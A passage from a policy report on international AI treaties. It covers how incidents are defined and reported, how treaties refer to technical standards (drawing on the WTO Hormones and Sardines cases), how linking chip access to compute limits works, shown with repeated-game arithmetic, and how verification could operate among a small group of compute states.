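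The agreements also define incidents differently, which complicates reporting. A compute agreement covers chips and training runs, a biological-risk agreement covers help with pathogens, and a human-rights convention covers harm to people's rights. A small model running on a laptop might give someone dangerous biological advice while falling far below the compute agreement's threshold. A single definition would therefore either miss important cases or result in every body receiving many irrelevant notices.

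Governments could instead agree on a common list of facts to record, such as what the system did, what it gained access to and how much computing power it used. Each body would then apply its own threshold to the same record. States outside the US-China channel have a reason to join this work early. The Tribune urges India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle those terms between themselves.

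Governments also have good reasons for secrecy. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Combining figures into totals, as the ozone convention does, protects each member's information less when there are few members. If only State A and State C have very large training runs, and the published total is 30, State A can subtract its own 18 and learn that State C had 12. Wide ranges, such as "20 to 40 runs", would reveal less.

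Secrecy can also hide a government's failures. The specialists who read the confidential annex should therefore have the right to say publicly when the summary is misleading, without revealing the details. The agreement could set a date, perhaps after three years, when the annex becomes public unless the members vote to keep particular passages secret.

Reporting channels don't help if the body that receives a report can ignore it, as the Security Council largely did with the 2003 report on North Korea. The World Trade Organization partly solves this problem by adopting a dispute panel's report automatically unless a party appeals or every member present, including the winning side, agrees to reject it. A compute agreement could use a similar rule for inspectors' findings. If inspectors found a serious breach, extra monitoring of the data centre would begin after 30 days unless all five other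 members voted against it.

A member of the compute agreement could weaken this remedy by refusing to approve new inspectors. The United States has similarly blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. As a result, a government that loses a trade dispute can stall the result by appealing. The compute agreement should therefore keep existing inspectors in office until the members appoint replacements.

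## Technical standards written outside the treaty

Officials can compare reports from different countries only if the people who wrote them measured the same things in the same way. Diplomats seldom know enough to write a test method, and a method in the text of a treaty is hard to update, so treaties usually refer instead to a technical standard, a document in which a specialist body sets out common rules or methods. Most technical standards are voluntary, but a treaty can give them legal effect, and how much depends on the wording of the reference.

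### Fixed references, moving references and presumptions

Drafters have three main tools:

- A fixed reference names one edition of a standard. A later edition changes nothing until the parties amend the reference.
- A moving reference points to whichever edition is current, so the parties' duties change when the standards body publishes a new one.
- A presumption of compliance treats a state that follows the standard as having met a broader duty, which the state could also meet in another way.

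Drafters can combine a presumption with either a fixed or a moving reference, because the reference determines only which text counts, while the presumption determines what a state gains by following that text.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses all three. Its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers product rules such as labelling and safety requirements. The agreement takes many of its definitions from the 1991 edition of a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for industry worldwide. ISO and IEC have since revised the guide, but the agreement keeps the 1991 definitions. It also presumes that a health or safety rule that follows international standards does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

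The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers food safety and animal and plant health. For food safety, it refers to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run, without specifying an edition. A standard that Codex adopts next year will therefore count the same as one from 1995.

Suppose Codex allows 10 micrograms of a veterinary drug per kilogram of beef (an invented figure). A government has three choices under the food-safety agreement:

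- It can adopt the Codex standard in full. The WTO then presumes that its rule is lawful.
- It can adopt only part of the standard, perhaps the limit but not the sampling method. This can satisfy the duty to "base" national rules on international standards, but the government does not get the presumption.
- It can set a stricter limit, such as 2 micrograms, if it has a scientific assessment of the risk.

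If a country's rule departs from the standard and restricts another country's exports, the exporting country can demand an explanation. A WTO committee can also ask Codex to re-examine a standard that governments are not using. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement with little effort, since a government that rejects a test often knows what is wrong with it.

### The Hormones and Sardines rulings

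The European Communities, the EU's predecessor at the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. Codex had adopted standards for five of the hormones. The WTO panel that first heard the case decided that a rule "based on" a standard had to conform to it, which meant giving the same level of protection.

In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that interpretation. The negotiators had used "based on" and "conform to" in different paragraphs, presumably on purpose. The panel's reading would also have turned Codex recommendations into binding rules, and the Appellate Body would not assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy duty without much clearer wording. It called a government's right to choose a higher level of protection an "autonomous right" rather than an exception, so a state that challenges that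 choice still has to make its case first. But the choice must rest on a risk assessment, and the European Communities lost because they did not have an adequate one for their ban.

The Sardines case, decided in 2002, concerned a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru exported a different fish. The Codex standard covered twenty other species and allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body settled three points under the agreement on product rules:

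- The duty to use international standards continues after a government has adopted a rule. The European regulation was older than the WTO agreement, but it still had to take account of the standard.
- A standard can have this effect even if the body that wrote it did not adopt it by consensus.
- A regulation that contradicts a standard does not use it "as a basis", and a government cannot pick only the relevant parts that it likes.

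A government can still reject a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim. The Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the Codex standard would work, and found that Peru had done so.

The two rulings are compatible, but Sardines better shows how much a voluntary document can matter later. Codex adopted its sardine standard in 1978, long before the WTO existed. The governments involved had little reason to bargain over it as if it were law, yet the WTO later ruled against a European regulation because it was not based on that standard. Governments now helping to write voluntary AI guidance should expect that a treaty may one day refer to it.

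### The 1995 vote on growth hormones

The WTO agreements took effect in January 1995. In July the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1995) met in Rome to consider the hormone limits. European governments moved to postpone the decision and lost by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that a secret vote contradicted the commission's promise of more transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several European governments immediately dissociated themselves from that warning.

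In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard, 1995). The Appellate Body later confirmed this. But the United States, which had asked for a WTO panel by April 1996, could still rely on the new limits in its case.

The European ban dated from 1988, so governments would probably have quarrelled over hormones even if the standards had no legal effect. Disputes over less contentious subjects are better evidence that legal effect mattered. At the same meeting, France reserved its position on standards for cereals and pulses because the WTO might use their optional provisions as a reference, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission. The Commission also reported that at another session, with no old trade war to explain their concern, some delegations wanted to rename a set of guidelines "to avoid any unexpected WTO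 consequences", and the text passed only after a vote of 46 to 16.

Politics can also stop a standard. At the 1995 meeting, the Europeans narrowly won a postponement of limits on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reports that Codex still had not adopted the limits twenty years and several risk assessments later. Many AI tests would be useless after a delay of even two years.

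### What AI standards bodies have produced

The best-known AI standards from ISO and IEC concern how organisations manage themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and internal reviews, and auditors can certify companies under it. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing risk. A treaty could sensibly oblige governments to require ISO/IEC 42001 certification from large developers. But neither standard contains a test for dangerous capabilities or sets a pass mark, so a certified company could have excellent records and still release a model that helps people make pathogens.

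The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, publishes technical recommendations that are voluntary unless national law adopts them. Its AI work includes a 2019 architecture for using machine learning in telecommunications networks. The architecture helps engineers connect systems, but it was not designed to measure whether a frontier model is safe.

The network of AI safety institutes, now abbreviated NAAIMES, has come closer to what a testing treaty needs. In July 2026 it issued *Best Practice* (2026), on automated evaluation of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents it as guidance for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. In an automated evaluation, software gives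 a model repeatable questions and scores the answers without a person judging each one. Another language model often does the scoring. A treaty that specified the questions would therefore also have to specify the scoring model, because a different one might fail answers that had previously passed.

By their own account, the institutes have only partly agreed on how to evaluate AI. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, called the network's agreement on evaluation methods a "preliminary consensus" in February. The UK AI Security Institute reports that members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but have not yet agreed on how to do it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that testing whole systems matters because people use AI, and meet its risks, through applications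 built on top of models. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that today's evaluations are inadequate.

Some of this work is precise enough to support a procedural duty. A protocol could require governments to have advanced models tested and to publish the method and its limitations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* already asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results. None of the documents described here could support a duty to keep dangerous models off the market, because that needs a measurement and an agreed limit. AI evaluators have no figure for a model's help with pathogens comparable to the Codex figure that a food laboratory can use to check a sample of beef.

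Membership is another difficulty. Where Codex and its two sister bodies have no standard, the WTO's food-safety agreement recognises only standards from organisations open to all WTO members. The safety institutes' network, which has ten members, would probably fail that test. ISO and IEC have far wider membership, but many of their national members are private or semi-private bodies. A treaty that gave ISO and IEC standards automatic legal force would let people outside government change governments' obligations to one another.

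AI standards may already have some treaty effect. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers all products, and it requires governments to base their testing procedures on international guides unless they can explain why these are inappropriate, for example for national security reasons. A robot containing an AI system is clearly a product, but a model that users reach over the internet may count as a service, which the agreement would not cover.

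### A test that becomes obsolete within a year

In the running example, the testing-standards protocol has fifty members. In January 2028 it accepts Edition 1 of a test for biological danger. The test has 1,000 written questions, and a developer may release a model that answers fewer than 200 correctly. By the end of the year, companies are selling similar models with tools that search databases and plan laboratory work. A model on its own still answers only 150 questions correctly, but with the tools it answers 700. In January 2029 the standards body publishes Edition 2, which tests the model and its tools together.

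A fixed reference in the treaty text keeps Edition 1 as the legal test until the members amend the protocol. If they agree at their meeting in June 2029 and ratification takes two years, Edition 2 applies from mid-2031, and only to the governments that have accepted it. By then it is probably obsolete too. Developers meanwhile know exactly what the law requires of them, but those requirements are outdated.

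Drafters can shorten the delay by naming the edition in a technical annex. Under the ozone convention, a change to an annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected. The same procedure could bring in Edition 2 by about the end of 2029. Any government that objected would stay with Edition 1.

A moving reference would bind all fifty governments to Edition 2 on the day it was published. A company that had passed Edition 1 in December and planned a release in February would have to start again, so the protocol would need a transition period, perhaps 90 days. The greater danger is that a future edition might be weaker. If industry members of the standards body persuaded it to drop the test with tools, the duties of all fifty governments would shrink without their consent.

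With a presumption, the protocol would require effective testing for biological danger and presume that Edition 1 was good enough. A careful government could start testing models with their tools in 2028, as soon as it noticed the problem, but a careless one could keep approving models under Edition 1 until somebody rebutted the presumption. In the Hormones case, 21 months passed between the American request for a panel and the Appellate Body's ruling, longer than the useful life of this test. An irrebuttable presumption would be worse. The Jean Monnet Program describes a version of this in NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, under which countries could not challenge another country for using an international food-safety standard.

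| Form of reference | Speed | State consent | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in the treaty text | Years | Each government accepts each new edition | High, but the test may be obsolete |
| Fixed, in an annex with a right to object | About six months after the members decide | Silence counts as acceptance | High, unless objections leave several editions in force |
| Moving | Immediate, or after a transition period | Governments consent once, in advance | Everyone knows which edition applies, but not what the next one will require |
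| Rebuttable presumption | Immediate for governments that want better tests; slow for the rest | Governments may choose another method | High for those who follow the standard, until somebody challenges it |

For the testing protocol, the best choice is probably a presumption tied to a named edition, with an expiry date. Edition 1 would lose its presumption after twelve months unless a technical committee of the members renewed it. The committee could suspend it within 30 days if evaluators showed that the test missed a serious danger. The duty to test effectively would continue throughout, so an expired edition would not leave a gap in the law. Drafters could borrow a rule from the WTO's food-safety agreement that lets a government act provisionally when the evidence is incomplete, provided it looks for better evidence and reviews its decision within a reasonable time. Definitions, by contrast,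 need to stay the same from one report to the next, so a fixed reference suits them well.

Even a presumption will not keep politics out of standard-setting, because the hormone vote took place under one. The protocol's parties could reduce the pressure on the standards body by setting the pass mark themselves. Specialists would write the questions and the scoring method, and the parties would decide how many correct answers are too many. Governments would still argue about the number, but a failed vote on it would not stop the specialists from improving the test.

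## Reciprocal linkage between agreements

Common tests can show that a government has broken its duties, but they do not give it a reason to keep them. States can supply a reason by making a benefit under one agreement depend on the government's conduct under another. Economists call this issue linkage, and it is reciprocal when each agreement's benefits depend on conduct under the other. Suppose the six compute states also make a chip agreement, promising to supply one another with advanced chips and the machines that make them. Under a reciprocal link, a state that exceeded the compute ceiling would lose its chip supply, and a state that withheld chips could no longer rely on the others to respect the ceiling.

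### Three purposes of linkage

Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit the pioneering work to Tollison and Willett (1979) and Sebenius (1983). Tollison and Willett saw linkage as a substitute for cash. Governments rarely pay one another for a concession, but they can offer a concession on another subject. The economist Giovanni Maggi (2016) later divided linkage into three forms, which Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, sets out in her survey of the research:

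- Negotiation linkage means bargaining over two subjects together. A state might accept a compute ceiling because the same talks offer it chips.
- Participation linkage uses the benefits of one agreement to persuade states to join another. Chip suppliers might sell only to members of the testing-standards protocol.
- Enforcement linkage means punishing a breach of one agreement under another. A compute state that hid a data centre might lose its chip deliveries.

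The talks that created the WTO are a very large example of negotiation linkage. Governments decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the resulting agreements as a package, including new rules on investment and intellectual property. There is little evidence that such packages make agreement more likely. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012), a study of European alliance talks between 1860 and 1945, found no earlier systematic evidence beyond a few case studies. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen 2022) reports that Poast's research showed that offers to link trade with security made a deal more likely and made it more likely to be credible later. But those talks involved only a few governments, and large packages take more effort to negotiate. If two agreements each have four possible outcomes, separate teams compare four each, while a joint team has to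 consider sixteen combinations.

Participation linkage deals with free-riding. A state benefits when others restrain dangerous AI, whether or not it joins them, so it may prefer to stay outside. But chip suppliers can refuse to sell to outsiders. Requiring states to join both agreements or neither can still backfire. Conconi describes a model, built with Carlo Perroni, in which this requirement tends to help if environmental duties matter little compared with trade and outsiders could otherwise free-ride. If the duties are expensive and free-riding is difficult, a country may prefer to join neither agreement. By the same logic, chip access could probably persuade a state to report its data centres, but tying chip access to a strict ceiling might drive the state out of both agreements.

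### One-way and reciprocal conditions

Many links between agreements run in only one direction. The European Union, for example, charges lower tariffs on goods from developing countries but can withdraw this preference if a country violates international conventions on forced labour. Vulnerable countries get even lower tariffs if they ratify a list of conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring. The EU sets these terms alone. A country that thinks the EU has treated it unfairly does not gain a right to ignore the forced-labour conventions.

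A WTO member that fails to protect foreign patents and copyrights can face tariffs on its exports, and a member that breaks trade rules can lose protection for its intellectual property abroad. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, reports that Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual-property duties towards the EU in retaliation for the EU's restrictions on bananas. This gave Ecuador, a small economy, a stronger threat than tariffs, because losing sales to Ecuador would hardly have affected the EU. Ecuador reached an understanding with the EU in 2001 without using the permission.

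One-way conditions suit a supplier that wants to influence others without limiting itself. Reciprocal conditions also limit the supplier, which makes its promises easier to believe. A government that has given up large training runs in exchange for chips needs some way to respond if the chips stop arriving.

### When a linked promise holds

No world authority can force the United States or China to keep an AI agreement, so each government will keep it only if it finds doing so worthwhile. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice every round. Here, the choice is to keep the agreement or cheat. A government that cheats gains immediately, but the others stop cooperating with it from the next round on.

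Let g be the gain from cheating and v the value of cooperation in each later round. Governments usually care less about later rounds, so let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. By cheating, it gives up δv in the next round, δ²v in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to vδ/(1−δ), so the government keeps the agreement if

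g ≤ vδ/(1−δ).

With δ = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.5v. The numbers in the table are illustrative and are not estimates for any real agreement.

| Agreement | g | v | Loss from cheating (1.5 × v) | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit alone | 6 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Chip access alone | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 7 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Chip access alone, during a chip shortage | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | Yes |
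| Both, linked, during a chip shortage | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | No |

The compute limit fails on its own because a government that cheats gains 6 and loses only 3. The chip access agreement deters cheating by more than it needs to, since a government that cheats gains 1 and loses 4.5. If a breach of either agreement ends both, the surplus of 3.5 from chip access covers the shortfall of 3 on compute. This calculation counts both gains because a government that expects to lose both agreements may as well cheat on both.

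A chip shortage would make withheld chips more valuable and raise the gain from cheating on the chip access agreement to 4. That agreement would still hold alone, but its spare deterrence would fall to 0.5, too little to cover the other agreement's shortfall. If the two were linked, both would fail.

Linking also changes how patient governments need to be. The condition for any agreement to hold can be rewritten as δ ≥ g/(g+v). Before the shortage, the compute limit alone requires a δ of at least 0.75, and chip access alone requires only 0.25. When linked, the two agreements require about 0.58. A government that expects the AI race to end within a few years may put much less weight on later rounds. If its δ were 0.5, the linked agreements would fail even without a shortage, while chip access alone would survive.

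Bernheim and Whinston worked out this logic in 1990 for companies that collude in several markets. They found that linking the markets doesn't help when the companies and markets are all alike and profits in each market are independent. The same applies to treaties. Two agreements that each had g = 6 and v = 2 would fail separately, and they would also fail if linked, because 12 is more than 6.

Governments can also keep only part of an agreement, a possibility the table leaves out. In Limão's model, they choose how far to cut tariffs and how heavily to tax pollution. If the subjects are unrelated, such as car tariffs and whaling rules, linking them strengthens the agreement that was harder to enforce and weakens the other. For the compute states, this could mean a lower ceiling but a less generous promise to supply chips. Linking can strengthen cooperation on both subjects only if the two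 policies affect each other in certain ways. In Limão's model, that requires pollution to cross borders, governments to care enough about it, and industries competing with imports not to be too powerful.

The gains from cheating may not simply add up either. If a government used withheld chips in a secret training run, each breach would make the other more profitable, and the total gain could exceed 10. If a secret lead in AI left it with little use for extra chips, the total might be only 7, and the linked agreements would hold even during the shortage. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) finds that linking adds deterrence when the subjects are substitutes, as in the second case.

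Spagnolo also suggests giving the subjects to independent national agencies, to stop a government from cheating on everything at once. Suppose each compute state put chip exports under an agency that the government could not easily overrule. The most a government could gain by cheating would then be 6, from the compute limit, while it would still risk losing 7.5, so the linked agreements would survive the shortage. In Spagnolo's model, a law requiring parliament to debate and approve any change to the agency's mandate is enough to make its independence credible. Real governments might escape that restriction more easily, especially where parliament is weak.

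Reciprocal links are particularly useful between states that want different things. Limão describes an earlier model in which two countries each valued a different issue. Cooperation on either issue alone failed because one country had nothing to lose by cheating. Linking the issues made cooperation on both possible. Similarly, one AI power might care mostly about limits on training and another mostly about chips. All these models assume that governments can see who has cheated, but a small group with weak means of checking often cannot.

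### Precedents in ozone and nuclear treaties

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to get states to join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from states outside the protocol from 1 January 1990, and exports to those states from 1 January 1993. Later provisions covered more chemicals, and products such as refrigerators that contained them. Parties also had to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals and stop giving new subsidies or credit for such exports. Technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals was exempt.

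Two details of the protocol would be worth copying in an AI treaty. First, a state outside the protocol can still trade if it submits data showing that it fully complies with the controls and a meeting of the parties finds that it does, so signing matters less than complying. Second, the protocol treats a state as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so a government could not join for the easy chemicals and keep unrestricted trade in the rest.

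The Montreal Protocol's trade bans linked trade to ozone policy in only one direction. A non-member's trade depended on its ozone policy, but a member could not resume making the chemicals in response to another country's restrictions on its exports. Every UN member state eventually joined the protocol. The bans probably helped, as did the fund for developing countries and the arrival of substitutes, but their effects are hard to separate.

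In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put import duties on goods from non-members. Vaaßen recounts that in Nordhaus's calculations, no coalition with efficient emission cuts was stable without penalties, but even small duties could sustain a large coalition. This result depends on members being willing to impose the duties, and Maggi points out that Nordhaus did not fully model how governments would choose them.

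The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is closer to an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections and accounting of nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article III forbids other parties from supplying them with nuclear material unless safeguards cover it.

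The two sides cannot enforce this exchange equally. A supplier can refuse to sell to a state that blocks inspectors, but the treaty does not let a buyer suspend inspections because it received too little help. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament. The other parties have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have done too little, but have no comparable way to put pressure on them.

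Exceptions can further weaken the incentive to join. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, exempted India from its usual conditions after India agreed to safeguards on its civilian facilities. This extended inspections to more reactors, but it showed other governments that a large enough country could obtain the treaty's benefits without joining. Chip suppliers would be similarly tempted to exempt a large customer.

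### Suspending duties after a breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides a basic form of enforcement linkage within a single treaty. If the compute ceiling and chip access were in one treaty, a material breach of the ceiling could entitle the other parties to suspend the chip provisions. Article 65 would first require a state seeking suspension to notify the other parties and, unless the matter was especially urgent, wait at least three months for objections. A supplier that wanted to stop a shipment within a week would need a faster procedure in the treaty.

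Article 60 does not allow a state to respond to a breach of one treaty by suspending a separate one, but international law also allows countermeasures. A state injured by a breach may temporarily stop performing other duties towards the offender, even under a different treaty, if its response is proportionate. It may not violate basic human rights or threaten force. Because countermeasures can target only the offender, withholding chips is a better response than suspending training limits, which a state cannot do towards one country alone.

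The drafters could therefore link the two agreements on these terms:

1. If an independent panel finds that a member exceeded the ceiling, the others stop new chip deliveries to it within 30 days and resume them when it complies.
2. If the panel finds that a member wrongly withheld chips, the others may withhold goods of similar value from it.
3. No member may exceed the ceiling or stop reporting incidents because of a dispute over chips.

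The third term makes the link only partly reciprocal, which weakens the threat against cheating. In the example without a shortage, the compute limit held because a cheater lost the value of both agreements. If the other members keep observing the limit after a breach, the cheater loses only chip access, worth 4.5, while it can gain 7 by cheating on both. To make up the difference, the members would have to add another benefit worth about 1.7 per round, such as access to one another's models. Still, letting a dispute over chip deliveries release six countries from a training limit would be worse.

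### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International governance of civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes a form of participation linkage for AI. States would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation checks whether a state's regulation of AI meets international standards.
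2. Certified states ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI forms part of the goods' supply chain.
3. They can also restrict exports of specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

Certification could depend on applying both the import and export rules. A country that met every safety standard but kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour might lose access to the other members' markets. This would make it harder for one supplier to undercut the rest. Trager and colleagues borrow from the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries prevent money laundering.

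The export rule looks easier to enforce than the import rule, because customs officers can identify a shipment of advanced chips but cannot tell by inspecting a car whether an engineer designed its brakes with an AI model from an uncertified country. To enforce the import rule, members would have to rely on company records or apply the ban only to a few products.

The organisation would also have to compare very different national laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some governments use absolute bans, while others allow an activity on certain conditions. France, Germany, Singapore, Chile and Peru rely only on absolute bans. An agreement written for one approach does not fit easily into the law of a country that uses the other. Certifiers could judge results instead of legal wording, for example by checking whether a regulator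 has ever stopped a dangerous release, but they would then need much more information from each government.

Accreditation bodies check the organisations that issue certificates, and existing international recognition arrangements between these bodies help countries to accept one another's results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly by whether their national accreditation body belongs to such an arrangement. The arrangements could save a developer from repeating a test in ten countries, but they would not show whether a government is willing to act when a powerful company fails the test.

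### Chips, models and money as incentives

Other proposals would exchange access to AI for safety duties more directly. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) would control the spread of advanced chips and is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues would offer AI infrastructure in exchange for such duties.

In the formula, v includes only what a government would lose in later rounds, so a benefit that nobody can withdraw does not deter cheating. The possible benefits differ greatly in how easily they can be withdrawn.

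| Benefit | What the supplier can withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Future deliveries and technical support | Chips already installed |
| Use of a model through the internet | All further use, almost immediately | Results already obtained |
| Published model weights | Nothing | The whole model |
| Share of income from AI | Future payments | Past payments |

Chips give the supplier some leverage because they age and their owners want better ones. A single delivery large enough for five years would reduce that leverage for most of the period, so smaller yearly deliveries would be better for enforcing an agreement. Access to models over the internet is the easiest to withdraw, but recipients know this. A hospital system that depended on a foreign model could stop working because of a diplomatic dispute over something else. Governments may refuse such an offer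 unless the agreement guarantees a notice period and continued service for essential uses.

### Coercion and trade law

Governments that need chips may feel they have no real choice but to accept the attached conditions. The law of treaties offers them little protection. It voids a treaty concluded under the threat or use of force, but the 1969 conference that adopted the rule dealt with economic pressure only in a separate declaration. Supporters of linkage can reply that a supplier does not coerce anybody by attaching conditions to an extra benefit. The EU's lower tariffs are such a benefit, because a country that loses them returns to the ordinary rate.

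That reply is much weaker if suppliers cut off chips that a country could previously buy freely, or if every available supplier belongs to the same group. Letting countries appeal to an independent panel would help, as would an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's for countries that meet the standards without joining. A government that objected to the treaty for political reasons could then keep its access to chips by behaving safely.

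Trade law is a more technical obstacle. WTO members generally may not discriminate between one another's goods, including chips. Spagnolo notes that the rules prevent governments from using trade sanctions to enforce cooperation on matters outside the trade system. He concludes that such limits reduce welfare, but his model leaves out the administrative costs of linking subjects.

Two exceptions in the WTO's agreement on trade in goods might cover AI. Article XX permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate unjustifiably or serve as disguised protectionism. Certification under published standards would have a better chance of meeting this test than a list of favoured countries. Article XXI permits measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". A WTO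 panel ruled in 2019 that it could examine whether such an emergency existed, so a government's own claim that one exists may not be enough.

The Montreal Protocol raised the same problem. Limão quotes the European Commission's concern about a country restricting trade with a WTO member that has not joined an environmental treaty. No state ever brought a WTO case against the protocol's bans, and once every state had joined, there were no non-members left to object. The compute states could not count on the same outcome. They could ask for a waiver, as governments did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another. But a waiver would need support from many states outside the compute agreement, and those states might ask for chips in return.

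### Poorer states

Certification could exclude countries that pose no danger. A government with no frontier developers might lack the staff to run an AI regulator, and its universities and hospitals would then lose access to chips. Members could also benefit from excluding others. Conconi describes a model by Limão in which a large country gives a small one lower tariffs in exchange for better labour or environmental standards. The large country then has a reason to raise its tariffs on everyone else, to make the special rate more valuable. Chip exporters might similarly restrict supplies to outsiders to make membership more attractive.

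The best reply is to match each country's duties to the risk it presents. A country without large data centres could receive provisional certification if it recorded chip imports and prevented resale. It would take on testing and inspection duties only when its computing capacity grew. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an additional ten years to meet its main controls, and its fund later paid for much of the work of meeting them. Many developing countries would probably refuse an AI agreement that offered neither extra time nor money.

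Linkage can also strengthen poorer states. Limão cites research by Abrego and colleagues suggesting that southern countries, which hold many environmental assets, should negotiate on trade and the environment together to gain leverage over northern trade barriers. Countries with minerals or cheap electricity for data centres could use them in AI talks in the same way, though countries without such resources would not benefit.

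### Disputes that spread

A dispute over one subject can end cooperation on another, as happened between the United States and North Korea. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States arranged for fuel oil and two new power reactors in return. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The fuel deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors monitoring the plutonium site and restarted its reactor. The freeze had probably kept North Korea from producing a lot of plutonium, so its collapse made the original problem worse.

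Long, Richardson and Stähler (2023), in *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements*, show why governments may prefer to keep agreements separate, or "ringfence" them, when they are uncertain about future benefits. In an invented example, a government gains 3 from chip access but loses 2 from a compute limit. If it can only leave both agreements together, it stays, because the total is still positive. If the loss rises to 5, it leaves both, although it would have kept chip access as a separate agreement. Linkage therefore preserves a weak agreement after a small shock, but after a large shock it ends a good agreement as well. In an earlier version of the paper, Long and colleagues state that ringfencing is better when the uncertainty is large enough.

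Uncertainty about AI is high, and a breakthrough that made bigger training runs much more valuable would affect all six compute states at once. Vaaßen finds that shocks that hit several countries together make linkage even less attractive.

Besides requiring a panel's finding, drafters can limit the damage by keeping each penalty proportionate and letting it expire unless the members renew it. They can also exempt incident reports from the link. If one of the compute states is in a dispute over a missed chip delivery and its AI agents break into a foreign data centre, the other states still need to learn of the break-in that day.

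## Verification in small groups with weak means of checking

The calculations for linked agreements left out the chance that a breach goes undetected. If one of the six compute states trained a model above the ceiling, the other five might spot a new data centre in satellite images, find a gap in the chip sales records or hear from a worried engineer. They might also learn nothing until the model was in use. Six governments can agree fairly quickly on what to look for, but one or two of them probably have most of the satellites and intelligence officers.

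Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions about each state:

- Did the computing that it declares really produce the models and outputs it says it did?
- Do those models have the properties that the agreement requires?
- Does the declared work account for all the capacity of its known data centres?
- Does it have other data centres, or large collections of chips, that nobody else knows about?

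A state that intended to cheat would do so where the others were least able to check. Thorough inspections of declared sites therefore add little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

### What the members can find out

Declarations are the easiest place to start. Each state lists its large data centres, the chips in them and its biggest training runs. The list may be false, but it gives the other members specific claims to test, and a large data centre missing from it is suspicious. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. It describes a system in which developers announce large training runs in advance and the company that rents out the chips checks the notice before supplying them. This adds a second check where private firms rent out computing power, but a government that uses its own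 data centre would be confirming its own notice.

States can gather intelligence without permission from the state they suspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders can detect most facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. A site that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant, while the cooling equipment at a 1,000-chip site looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. These estimates are for facilities that nobody has tried to hide, and the figure of 10,000 rests on a single piece of open research.

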